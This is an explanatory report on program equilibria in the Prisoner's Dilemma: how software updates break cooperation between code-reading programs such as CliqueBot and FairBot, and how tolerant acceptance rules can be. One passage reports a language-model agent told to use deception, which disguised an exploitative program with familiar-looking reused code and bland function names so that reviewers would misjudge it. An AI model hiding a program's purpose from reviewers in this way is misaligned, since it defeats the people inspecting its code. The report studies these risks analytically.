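# Keeping source-code cooperation intact across software updates

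## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, and why an update can stop them

In a program game, each side submits a computer program that reads the other side's program and then chooses an action. This lets two self-interested parties cooperate where game theory otherwise predicts that both will refuse, because each program can make its cooperation depend on the other's code. Economists and computer scientists have studied such programs since the 1980s, mostly assuming that each side submits its program once and never changes it. But developers fix bugs, rename variables and add features, and any of these changes can make the other program stop cooperating.

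Practical uses lie mostly in the future. Interviewed in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, one of the field's main contributors, gave the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system deciding where its money goes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds the examples of smart contracts and of language models, where the "program" is a prompt written by a person. Language models can also write the programs, as in the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

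### The game and its equilibrium

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players can either raise their own payoff by 1 or raise the other player's by 3, and each cares only about their own. Giving the other player 3 counts as cooperating, and taking 1 counts as defecting. That produces the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
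|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the same payoffs, as does the rest of this report. Game theorists label them R = 3 (both cooperate), P = 1 (both defect), T = 4 (defecting against a cooperator) and S = 0 (cooperating against a defector). In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

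In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) kept these payoffs but had the players choose programs instead of actions. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each submits a program to a shared computer, which runs both. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

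A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no side gains by replacing only its own. For two programs p and q, in notation slightly simpler than that of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, the condition for the first side is

U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every alternative program p′,

where U₁ is the first side's payoff, and the second side has a matching condition. Two programs that always defect meet it, since a lone switch to cooperating turns a payoff of 1 into 0. So the bad outcome survives in the program game, but it now has company.

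### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program takes four lines. "Counterpart" here means the program on the other side of the interaction.

```
if counterpart's code == my own code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Oesterheld credits the idea to Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. Howard discovered McAfee's unpublished article only when his own paper, *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, was about to go to print. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) later introduced the name CliqueBot.

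If both sides submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each side gets 3. If one side submits a different program, the other side's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. The side that switched then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are worse than 3, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

How a program refers to its own source matters for updates. A program cannot contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Howard therefore wrote the program in two parts, the second of which quotes the first. The program checks that its counterpart's text begins with the quoted passage, followed by the same passage in quotation. Many later authors instead give every program access to its own source.

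### One changed character

Adding a single space to one of the two copies makes both programs defect. The original, A, compares the edited copy, A′, with its own text, finds a difference and defects. A′ does the same with A. Each payoff falls from 3 to 1, even though the edit was not malicious.

The literature has many versions of this accident. Howard inserted extra spaces into a line of his program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gets the same result by changing a comment, which doesn't affect how a program runs. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, concluded that the exact-copy equilibrium is unlikely to arise in practice. The worry in most of these papers is that two people writing separately will never produce the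 same text. Updates raise a different worry, that two programs with the same text will stop matching when one side changes its copy.

CliqueBot defects whenever one player's program changes and the other's does not. This sustains the equilibrium, because nobody gains by cheating, but it also means that updating one program ends cooperation. CliqueBot only compares the programs' text, so it cannot distinguish a corrected typo from an attempt to collect a payoff of 4.

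A mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because either side could restore cooperation alone, the first by going back to A or the second by adopting A′. But if both switch on the same night, they swap versions and keep defecting.

An incomplete update can have a worse result. Howard notes that anyone who adds spaces to his program must also change the stored quotation to match. If the developer forgets, the new program still carries the quotation of A, so it recognises A and cooperates, while A doesn't recognise the new program and defects. The updated side gets 0 and the other side gets 4. Howard doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the program he printed. CliqueBot's safety therefore depends on the developer updating the code and the stored quotation together.

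### Programs that look at behaviour

An obvious response is for a program to check whether its counterpart behaves as it does, regardless of how the counterpart's code is written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge considered this in *Program equilibrium* (2011) and noted that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Researchers have therefore built programs that check only what the counterpart will do in the particular game being played. Three of these programs recur in the literature.

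FairBot searches for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though the reasoning looks circular. Other papers call the same program DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Practical versions search only proofs up to a fixed length.

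Grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε (say, one time in twenty) and otherwise runs the counterpart's program and copies its action. When two such programs are paired, each simulates the other, and the simulations nest until one eventually cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain then copies that action. If ε were zero, the simulations would never end.

PrudentBot is a FairBot that cooperates only if it can also prove that its counterpart defects against a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues added this requirement because FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting.

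An extra space or a new comment should make no difference to any of the three, which is a large improvement on CliqueBot. But Cooper and colleagues observe that if the counterpart is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, which is a bigger problem for FairBot and PrudentBot than for grounded FairBot. There is also no agreed standard for how much robustness is enough. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive notion in this field and that papers usually don't formalise it. He thought it clear that a harmless deviation should leave both sides with a decent payoff, but much less clear which deviations count as harmless. For example, it is unclear how hard a program should punish a counterpart that starts to defect 5% more often.

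### What counts as an update

An update, for present purposes, is any change to a program that goes on acting for the same side. The new version is the old one's successor. Five kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Refactoring rewrites the code and aims to leave its behaviour alone. Oesterheld's example is one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate".
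- A bug fix changes behaviour on some inputs, such as a counterpart whose code is long enough to crash the old version.
- A changed parameter leaves the method in place and alters a number in it. Lowering ε in a grounded FairBot is one case, and shortening the proofs that a FairBot will search is another.
- A new cooperation method replaces the reasoning altogether, as when a developer retires CliqueBot in favour of FairBot. Any CliqueBot still in service will defect against the replacement.
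- A hostile update passes the counterpart's checks and then defects.

The boundaries between these kinds of edit are less firm than the list suggests. Filan noticed that Oesterheld's two programs are not equivalent, because each cooperates only with its own text. If a program compares other code with its own, even a refactoring changes which programs it cooperates with. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its kind, since changing "cooperate" to "defect" can take fewer keystrokes than reformatting a file.

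Changes outside the source file can also count as updates. Howard counted any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so a program that keeps a record of past games becomes a different "type" each time it writes to the record. By the same reasoning, a new configuration file, a retrained model or a reworded prompt is an update, at least if the other program's test covers it. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and letting everything else vary.

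Even when one organisation runs every copy of a program, updating them in batches means that old and new versions will meet. Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. In such a tournament, ten identical CliqueBots play nine games each and earn 27 points apiece. If five of them are updated, each of the ten earns 3 points in each of four games against its own version and 1 point in each of five games against the other, for a total of 17. The programs still on the old version lose the same 10 points they would lose if the other five had become unconditional defectors.

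### The code read and the code run

All of these results assume that the code a program reads is the code its counterpart runs. Tennenholtz's setting guarantees this because a single computer reads and executes the submitted files. Two companies running programs on their own machines have no such guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and point out that an outsider can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights.

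Updates make it especially hard to assume that the code a program reads is the code it will face. A developer can show version 1, wait for the counterpart to approve it, and install version 2 before either program acts. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which code is running on it, gives partial protection against this switch. Without protection, a program can correctly judge the code it read and still lose because it faces different code.

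### Three remedies and the risk they share

A program's acceptance rule is the test it uses to decide whether a counterpart or successor qualifies for cooperation. Each remedy changes either this rule or what developers do around it.

Version-tolerant matching lets a counterpart's code differ from the expected code within stated limits. A successor commitment is a condition that a program or its developer places on every later version, such as continuing to cooperate with programs that cooperated with the old one. A staged transition carries out the update in announced steps, including a period when old and new versions accept each other.

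Only the first has clear forerunners in this literature. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as copies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) takes up the idea that one should sometimes cooperate with similar but not identical opponents. Barasz and colleagues considered giving CliqueBot a list of approved programs, but were unenthusiastic because someone outside the program must do all the reasoning about which programs belong on it.

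All three remedies let more programs qualify, which may include some that defect. Exploitability is the expected payoff that a user can lose under an acceptance rule when an accepted counterpart defects. With the standard payoffs, a user who cooperates with a defector gets 0 points instead of the 1 point they would have got by refusing. If one in twenty accepted counterparts defects, the user loses an average of 0.05 points per accepted game. A correctly maintained CliqueBot has zero exploitability as long as the code it reads is the code that runs, but it loses 2 points whenever it turns away a harmless update.

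Loose rules have failed in practice. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries checked the opposing program for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected.

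## Checking which updates break cooperation

Before releasing an update, a developer can work out whether it will end cooperation. The developer pairs the new version with every program it is going to meet and finds out what each side does:

1. List every version still in service on either side, and add the new one.
2. For each pair, find out what the first program does when it reads the second, and what the second does when it reads the first.
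3. Record both actions and both payoffs in a table.
4. Compare the new version's results with those of the version it replaces.

The second step checks how each program acts toward the other, because the two can act differently. For instance, a half-updated copy of Howard's program cooperates with an original that defects against it. The check should also pair the new version with itself, since both sides may eventually install it. Five versions make 15 pairs, including each version with itself, and a sixth adds 6 more.

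For simple programs, running the pair is enough, but programs that act at random need many runs. A grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 cooperates with a defector about once in twenty games, so a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Tests also cover only the inputs tried. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if one side judges a program only by its behaviour on certain test inputs, the other side can change its behaviour on every other input unnoticed.

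Proofs avoid both problems, but people make mistakes in them. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked readers a question about two short programs, marked it "easy" and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues later proved that answer wrong.

Software can do some of this checking. Two members of Barasz's team wrote a program that computes outcomes for a class of proof-based programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to verify outcomes for programs that search only proofs of limited length. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about how long a proof must be, they state that dependence in their theorem. A developer's table also needs to allow for entries of this kind.

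### Five kinds of update

The table below applies the method to the five kinds of update. In each column, two copies of the program named at the top start out cooperating, and then one copy receives the update. Each cell gives the payoff of the side that kept the old version, then the payoff of the side that updated. The entries follow from published definitions and theorems, but the table is new.

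Some of the programs have adjustable parameters. FairBot and PrudentBot have a search budget, which is the length of the longest proof they will look for. The grounded FairBot here has ε = 0.05. PrudentBot also has a threshold θ, which Oesterheld added to handle programs that act randomly. With this threshold, PrudentBot's extra proof only has to show that the counterpart defects with probability at least θ against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

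| Update to one copy | CliqueBot | FairBot | Grounded FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | 1, 1 | 3, 3 if the proof still fits the budget | 3, 3 | 3, 3 if both proofs still fit |
| Bug fix that affects play against some other program | 1, 1 | 3, 3 if the proof still fits | 3, 3 | 3, 3 if the proofs still fit, unless the fix makes it cooperate with DefectBot |
| Changed parameter | 1, 1 | Smaller budget: 3, 3 down to some limit, then 1, 1 | Different ε above zero: 3, 3 | Different θ: 3, 3 |
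| New method | To FairBot: 1, 1 | To grounded FairBot: 3, 3 | To PrudentBot: 3, 3 if θ is at most 0.95, otherwise 0.95, 1.15 | To FairBot: 3, 3 |
| Update that always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.95, 1.15 | 1, 1 |

CliqueBot loses cooperation in every row. The other three programs keep cooperating after most harmless updates, and the conditions in their cells show what a developer should check. In the last row, only the grounded FairBot can be exploited, because it cooperates with a defector 5% of the time. That row assumes that the code a program reads is the code the other side runs. If the other side can swap its code after it has been read, any of the four programs can end up with 0.

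### Why two differently written FairBots cooperate

The FairBot column depends on Löb's theorem. For a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, let □p mean "there is a proof of p in this system". By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □p → p, meaning that p is true if it has a proof, then the system proves p.

For most statements nobody can prove the first part, but FairBot's code makes it true. If FairBot finds a proof that both sides will cooperate, it cooperates, which helps make that conclusion true.

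Barasz and colleagues used this to show that two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them. Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one will. This comes straight from their code.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
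3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This joins line 3 to line 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as the statement p.

Only line 1 depends on the programs' code, so an update that keeps line 1 true also keeps cooperation, at least while the programs can search proofs of any length. The developer can rename every variable or move to another programming language. Barasz and colleagues note that the two FairBots can even use different formal systems, as long as both contain a common core that supports the argument. But if a developer adds a rule that FairBot must refuse any program longer than a million characters, line 1 fails for those programs, and so does cooperation with them.

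Intuition is a poor guide to these outcomes. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, around 95% wrongly predicted defection. Most thought that each program would wait for the other until the search ran out.

An update meant to make a program more cooperative can also break cooperation. Suppose a developer thinks FairBot is too suspicious and reverses its default, so that it cooperates unless it can prove that the counterpart will defect. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". When an old FairBot meets the new CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot's side gets 4 and CUPOD's side gets 0. If the other side then installs CUPOD as well, both defect and get 1 each, because Löb's theorem applies to "both defect" just as it does to "both cooperate", at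 least when the search budgets are large.

The outcome of FairBot against CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD, and vice versa. Swapping the words in both programs must also swap the actions they take, so the two programs take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

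Simplifying PrudentBot's code can also break cooperation. PrudentBot searches for its first proof in Peano Arithmetic and its second in a slightly stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. A developer might reasonably merge these into a single search in Peano Arithmetic, but Barasz and colleagues warn that the merged program would no longer cooperate with itself. Proving that a PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that it will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this, because it cannot prove its own consistency. For the same reason, the merged program would defect against the old PrudentBot and against FairBot.

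### When the search budget runs out

The five-line proof assumes that each FairBot can search without limit. A real program has to stop at some point, so an update can also break cooperation by shortening the search or making the necessary proof longer.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* covers two FairBots that each search proofs of up to k characters. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. Suppose the formal system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of length at most f(k), where f grows faster than the logarithm of k by a margin that depends on the proof system. The theorem implies that p(k) then holds for every k above some limit, but it doesn't give a number for that limit that a developer could compare with a program's budget.

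If a developer cuts one FairBot's budget below the limit, that FairBot finds no proof and defects. The other FairBot can't prove that it cooperates, because that would be false, so it defects as well, and both get 1. Each side loses 2 points, but neither can exploit the other. A CUPOD with too small a budget can be exploited. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters meets DefectBot. No proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters, so CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, which they put at around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

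Lengthening a program's code can break cooperation, just as cutting the search budget can, because a proof about the program has to refer to its code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* therefore gives each program a budget of k + G(ℓ), which grows with the length ℓ of its counterpart's code in characters. The main theorem requires G(ℓ) to be greater than 6f(2^ℓ). In a proof system where encoding a proof lengthens it only in proportion, f(k) can be the square of the base-2 logarithm of k, so the requirement becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². A counterpart of 1,000 characters then requires more than 6 million extra characters of search, and one of 2,000 characters requires more than 24 million.

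With budgets of this kind, any two programs that follow the same fairness rule will cooperate if the k of each is above a threshold that depends on the pair. If one side releases a new version, the threshold may rise above the k of the other side's program, even though that program hasn't changed. A FairBot with a fixed budget is more vulnerable because its budget doesn't increase for longer code.

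Trying every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so budgets of millions of characters would be useless to programs that searched this way. Critch and colleagues observe that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A developer could therefore send a proof with each update, but if an update made the stored proof invalid, the other program would have to return to a slow search. Critch and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much the two programs may differ and how quickly each can check the other, but they leave open how far two FairBots could differ and still finish on an ordinary computer.

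Researchers have disagreed about whether the PrudentBot results hold when search is limited. Barasz and colleagues were confident that bounded versions of all their programs would work with the right parameters. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to show this. Duclaux and colleagues point out that one can prove that a search of a given length will fail, but the proof may be longer than the search. PrudentBot needs such a proof because a FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search fails. The PrudentBot column is therefore less certain for real programs than the FairBot column.

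### Switching from one method to another

A developer who replaces FairBot with a grounded FairBot changes the whole basis of cooperation, from proving things about the counterpart to running it. One might expect the two methods to clash. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that they don't. His theorem covers FairBot, grounded FairBot, PrudentBot and a program called CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues designed CIMCIC to cooperate if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the counterpart's. Any two of the four cooperate with each other, and each pair is a program equilibrium, provided that

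ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε.

The argument for FairBot and grounded FairBot is similar to the earlier one. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates would imply that it does, and by Löb's theorem, both cooperate. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of the four.

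The limit on ε ensures that a program can't gain by defecting against a grounded FairBot. A program that always defects gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 points for cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3. The limit comes from the standard payoffs, so it changes if they do. If defecting against a cooperator gave 5 points instead of 4, the average would be 1 + 4ε and the limit would fall to 1/2. A program could then gain by defecting against a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.6, even though the FairBot's code hadn't changed.

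The limit on θ is easier to break by accident. Suppose a PrudentBot with θ = 0.90 regularly meets a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. Against DefectBot, the grounded FairBot defects 95% of the time, so it passes PrudentBot's test, and both sides get 3. The PrudentBot's developer then decides to be stricter and raises θ to 0.99. The grounded FairBot now fails the test, and PrudentBot defects. The grounded FairBot still cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise copies PrudentBot's defection. The average payoffs become

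- PrudentBot: 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15
- grounded FairBot: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

The side that changed nothing loses 2.05 points, and the side that updated loses 1.85. At exactly θ = 0.95 the two would still cooperate. The wording of one proposition in Oesterheld's note implies that they would not, but its proof and the main theorem both allow cooperation at equality.

The developer could easily miss this, because the new PrudentBot cooperates with the old one, with other PrudentBots at any θ, and with FairBot. It would pass the test in the "Changed parameter" row of the first table, where the new version is paired only with the one it replaces. The break appears only when the developer also pairs it with the other side's grounded FairBot, as in this table of version pairs, which lists PrudentBot's payoff first.

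| | FairBot | Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.15 | PrudentBot, θ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot, θ = 0.90** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.45, 0.85 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot, θ = 0.99** | 3, 3 | 1.15, 0.95 | 1.45, 0.85 | 3, 3 |

The third column shows that the grounded FairBot's developer can cause the same problem by raising ε. A higher ε is useful because it shortens the chain of simulations between two grounded FairBots, which averages 1/ε programs. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts that average from 20 to about 7, but it also lowers 1 − ε to 0.85, below the θ of a PrudentBot that had been cooperating.

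A break like this matters more when the two programs meet often. The stricter PrudentBot's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.63 if one in five of its counterparts is a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 and the rest are FairBots. Developers who publish their ε and θ could avoid this loss by checking one inequality before each release.

Oesterheld's theorem sets aside limits on proof length, which he says matter little for his purposes. They matter more for updates, because an update can make one program too long for the other to analyse, and the two may then defect even though they satisfy both of his conditions.

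### More players and other games

Much of this depends on the game being a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooper and colleagues studied how far programs that simulate each other can cooperate in other games. The obvious extension of the grounded FairBot to three players fails because each program has to simulate two others. If it simulates each with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the simulations multiply and may never finish.

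Simulating one of the other players at random doesn't always help. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points from one of them to the other. Everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate. Player 2 still gains by defecting if only player 1 punishes it, but its payoff falls to 5 if player 3 also punishes it by defecting. So player 1 has to know whom to punish. If it simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

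Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the players in each of those rounds. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so it has fewer rounds to simulate. The process eventually stops with probability 1, even if the players use different values of ε, so a developer can change ε without making the other programs run forever.

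With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. Without shared random numbers, this is still true in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the three-player example. In other games the range is narrower. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can reach every outcome that code-comparing programs such as Tennenholtz's can.

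Simulation has a clear advantage for updates because two programs that act the same usually get the same treatment. But in the version with shared random numbers, if a simulated program reads its own private random numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the other players' policies may punish the program. The rule depends on whether the program reads the numbers because no general procedure can decide whether they affect its action. An update that adds a private random draw could therefore end cooperation even if the program never uses the result.

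### Programs that language models rewrite

All of these results concern programs that researchers designed by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closer to frequent software updates, because its language models repeatedly rewrote their programs. In each match, two agents running the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program to play 10 rounds of a game. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results before writing a new program for the next match. Each run lasted 10 matches, and the researchers did 10 runs for each pairing. One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator scored 5 and the other payoffs were standard. The other was the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

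Each agent was told to maximise its score, to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or to maximise it using deception where that helps. An agent could study only its opponent's previous program before writing its own, so its program had to play against a newer version than the one the agent had studied. The finished program could, however, read the opponent's current code during play.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. From the second match onwards, it found that only 9.9% of new programs showed no reaction to the opponent. Most defended against the previous program, tried to exploit it or copied parts of it. When the other side can read your latest version, its next one may well be a response to yours, so a table of results for past version pairs is a weak guide to how future versions will interact.

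The revisions also changed what cooperation depended on. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such a program responds only to its opponent's moves, so refactoring the opponent's code cannot disrupt its cooperation. But it needs repeated rounds, because a single-round game has no earlier move to copy. In the Coin Game, where good play takes more planning, the programs mostly grew more complex.

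Cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. In simulations where successful types spread, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. The study reports average payoffs for each pairing of instructions, so it doesn't show how often a particular revision started or ended cooperation.

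One deceptive agent in the Coin Game illustrated a hostile update. After reading its opponent's code, it planned to predict the opponent's next move and exploit it. In its written plan, it told the programmer to reuse the opponent's own functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar", and to hide the prediction behind bland function names. The finished program contained the prediction step, so a reader who judged it by its resemblance to the previous code would have misunderstood its purpose.

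In a separate experiment, the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar code. Pairs of these programs, written independently, cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20-round games. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. It is hard to tell how much of this came from comparing code, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did this without comparing code would have cooperated in every round.

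Language models might also help fill in the table. The same researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the class names disguised and 84.2% with nearly all the names in the code scrambled. So renaming did little harm, which is encouraging for anyone checking a refactoring. Models did worse on strategies that act at random, as a grounded FairBot does. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of 12% would be too high for this job, because about three of the 25 actions in a table of five versions would be wrong.

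## Working out how much tolerance is safe

Once a developer knows which updates end cooperation, they can loosen the acceptance rule so that fewer updates do. How far to loosen it depends on how much harm the rule's errors cause and on how other developers respond to a looser rule.

### What each mistake costs

An acceptance rule can mistakenly refuse a harmless update or accept a hostile one. With the standard payoffs, the first mistake loses the user R − P = 2 points and the second loses P − S = 1 point, so a wrong refusal loses twice as much as a wrong acceptance.

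Suppose a share h of updates are hostile and the user can't tell which. Accepting all of them gives an average payoff of (1 − h)R + hS, while refusing all of them gives P. Accepting is better as long as

h < (R − P)/(R − S) = 2/3.

By this calculation, a user should accept every update even if 60% of them are hostile. This is true only because a user who cooperates with a defector loses little under the standard payoffs. If the loss were larger, with S = −10, the break-even share of hostile updates would fall to 2/13, or about 15%.

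| Share of hostile updates | Accept all, S = 0 | Accept all, S = −10 | Refuse all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.85 | 2.35 | 1 |
| 15% | 2.55 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.90 | −6.10 | 1 |

These figures were calculated for this report from the standard payoffs and are not published results. The calculation assumes that a harmless new version cooperates if the user accepts it and defects if the user refuses it, as a FairBot would. If it cooperated either way, the user would get 4 by refusing and would have no selfish reason to accept any new version.

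Most rules accept some updates and refuse others. To compare two rules, a developer should look at the extra updates that the looser one lets in. Take an invented example with 1,000 updates, of which 50 are hostile:

- A strict rule accepts 600 harmless updates and no hostile ones.
- A looser rule accepts 900 harmless updates and 20 hostile ones.
- A very loose rule accepts 940 harmless updates and all 50 hostile ones.

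Moving from the strict rule to the looser one gains 600 points from harmless updates and loses 20 points to hostile ones if S = 0, or 220 if S = −10, so the move is worthwhile in both cases. Moving from the looser rule to the very loose one gains only 80 more points and loses another 30 if S = 0, or 330 if S = −10. This second move is therefore a mistake if S = −10. Although only 5% of all updates are hostile, 43% of the 70 extra updates that the very loose rule accepts are hostile.

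### Why the share of hostile updates changes with the rule

The analysis so far treats the share of hostile updates as fixed. But developers decide whether to write hostile updates, and a lax rule gives them a reason to. If a rule accepts everything, a developer who was getting 3 points can get 4 by releasing a version that defects. The share of hostile updates that a user saw under a strict rule is therefore a poor guide to the share under a lax one. The language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* often rewrote their programs to exploit the code they had just read, so publishing an acceptance rule may lead developers to design updates that pass it.

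To deter these updates, the rule has to catch enough of them. Let d be the catch rate, the probability that the rule recognises a hostile update and the user defects against it. The attacker gets T if the update passes and P if it doesn't. A developer who can get R by cooperating gains nothing from attacking if

(1 − d)T + dP ≤ R, which means d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/3.

At a catch rate of one in three, the attacker averages 3. At one in four, the average rises to 3.25, and the attacker gains by attacking. This calculation is also new. It doesn't include the victim's payoff, S, because the attacker's gain doesn't depend on how badly the victim is hurt. Lowering S makes a mistake worse for the victim without making the attacker any easier to deter.

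Refusing harmless updates makes deterrence harder. Suppose the rule refuses a share f of them, and a developer has to update, perhaps to fix a security flaw. An honest update then earns 3 − 2f on average, and the required catch rate rises to (1 + 2f)/3. If the rule refuses one harmless update in five, it must catch 47% of hostile ones. A developer who can stay on the old version still gets 3, so the required catch rate for them remains one third.

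The calculation also assumes that the attacker cares only about the payoffs of a single game. If the user would notice the defection and refuse just one later game that would have been cooperative, the attacker would gain 1 point now but lose 2 later, so the rule wouldn't need to catch anything. But an attacker who can come back under a new name avoids that loss.

Some attackers may want to do damage whatever the consequences for themselves, and no catch rate deters them. The break-even calculation still applies to these attackers, although catching some of them helps. With S = −10 and 20% of updates hostile regardless of the rule, accepting everything gives the user 0.4 points on average. A rule that catches a third of the hostile updates and accepts all the harmless ones raises this to 1.13, slightly better than refusing everything.

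Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, derived a similar condition while studying something else, namely why people cooperate with strangers in one-off experiments. Their players believe that if they plan to cooperate and then switch to defecting, the other person may notice and defect too. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other person b. It is rational if

(chance of being noticed) × (chance that the other person cooperates) × b > c.

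The paper gives no figure for the standard payoffs, but these correspond to b = 3 and c = 1. With these values, a player who is sure the other will cooperate unless they notice a defection should also cooperate if the chance of being noticed is above 1/3, which matches the catch rate above. If the player is only 80% sure, the chance has to be above 42%.

In this model, deterrence depends on the chance of detection that the player believes in, which may differ from the true one. A rule that catches half of all hostile updates won't deter a developer who thinks it catches a tenth. The user could publish the catch rate, but publishing the details of the test would also help attackers get past it.

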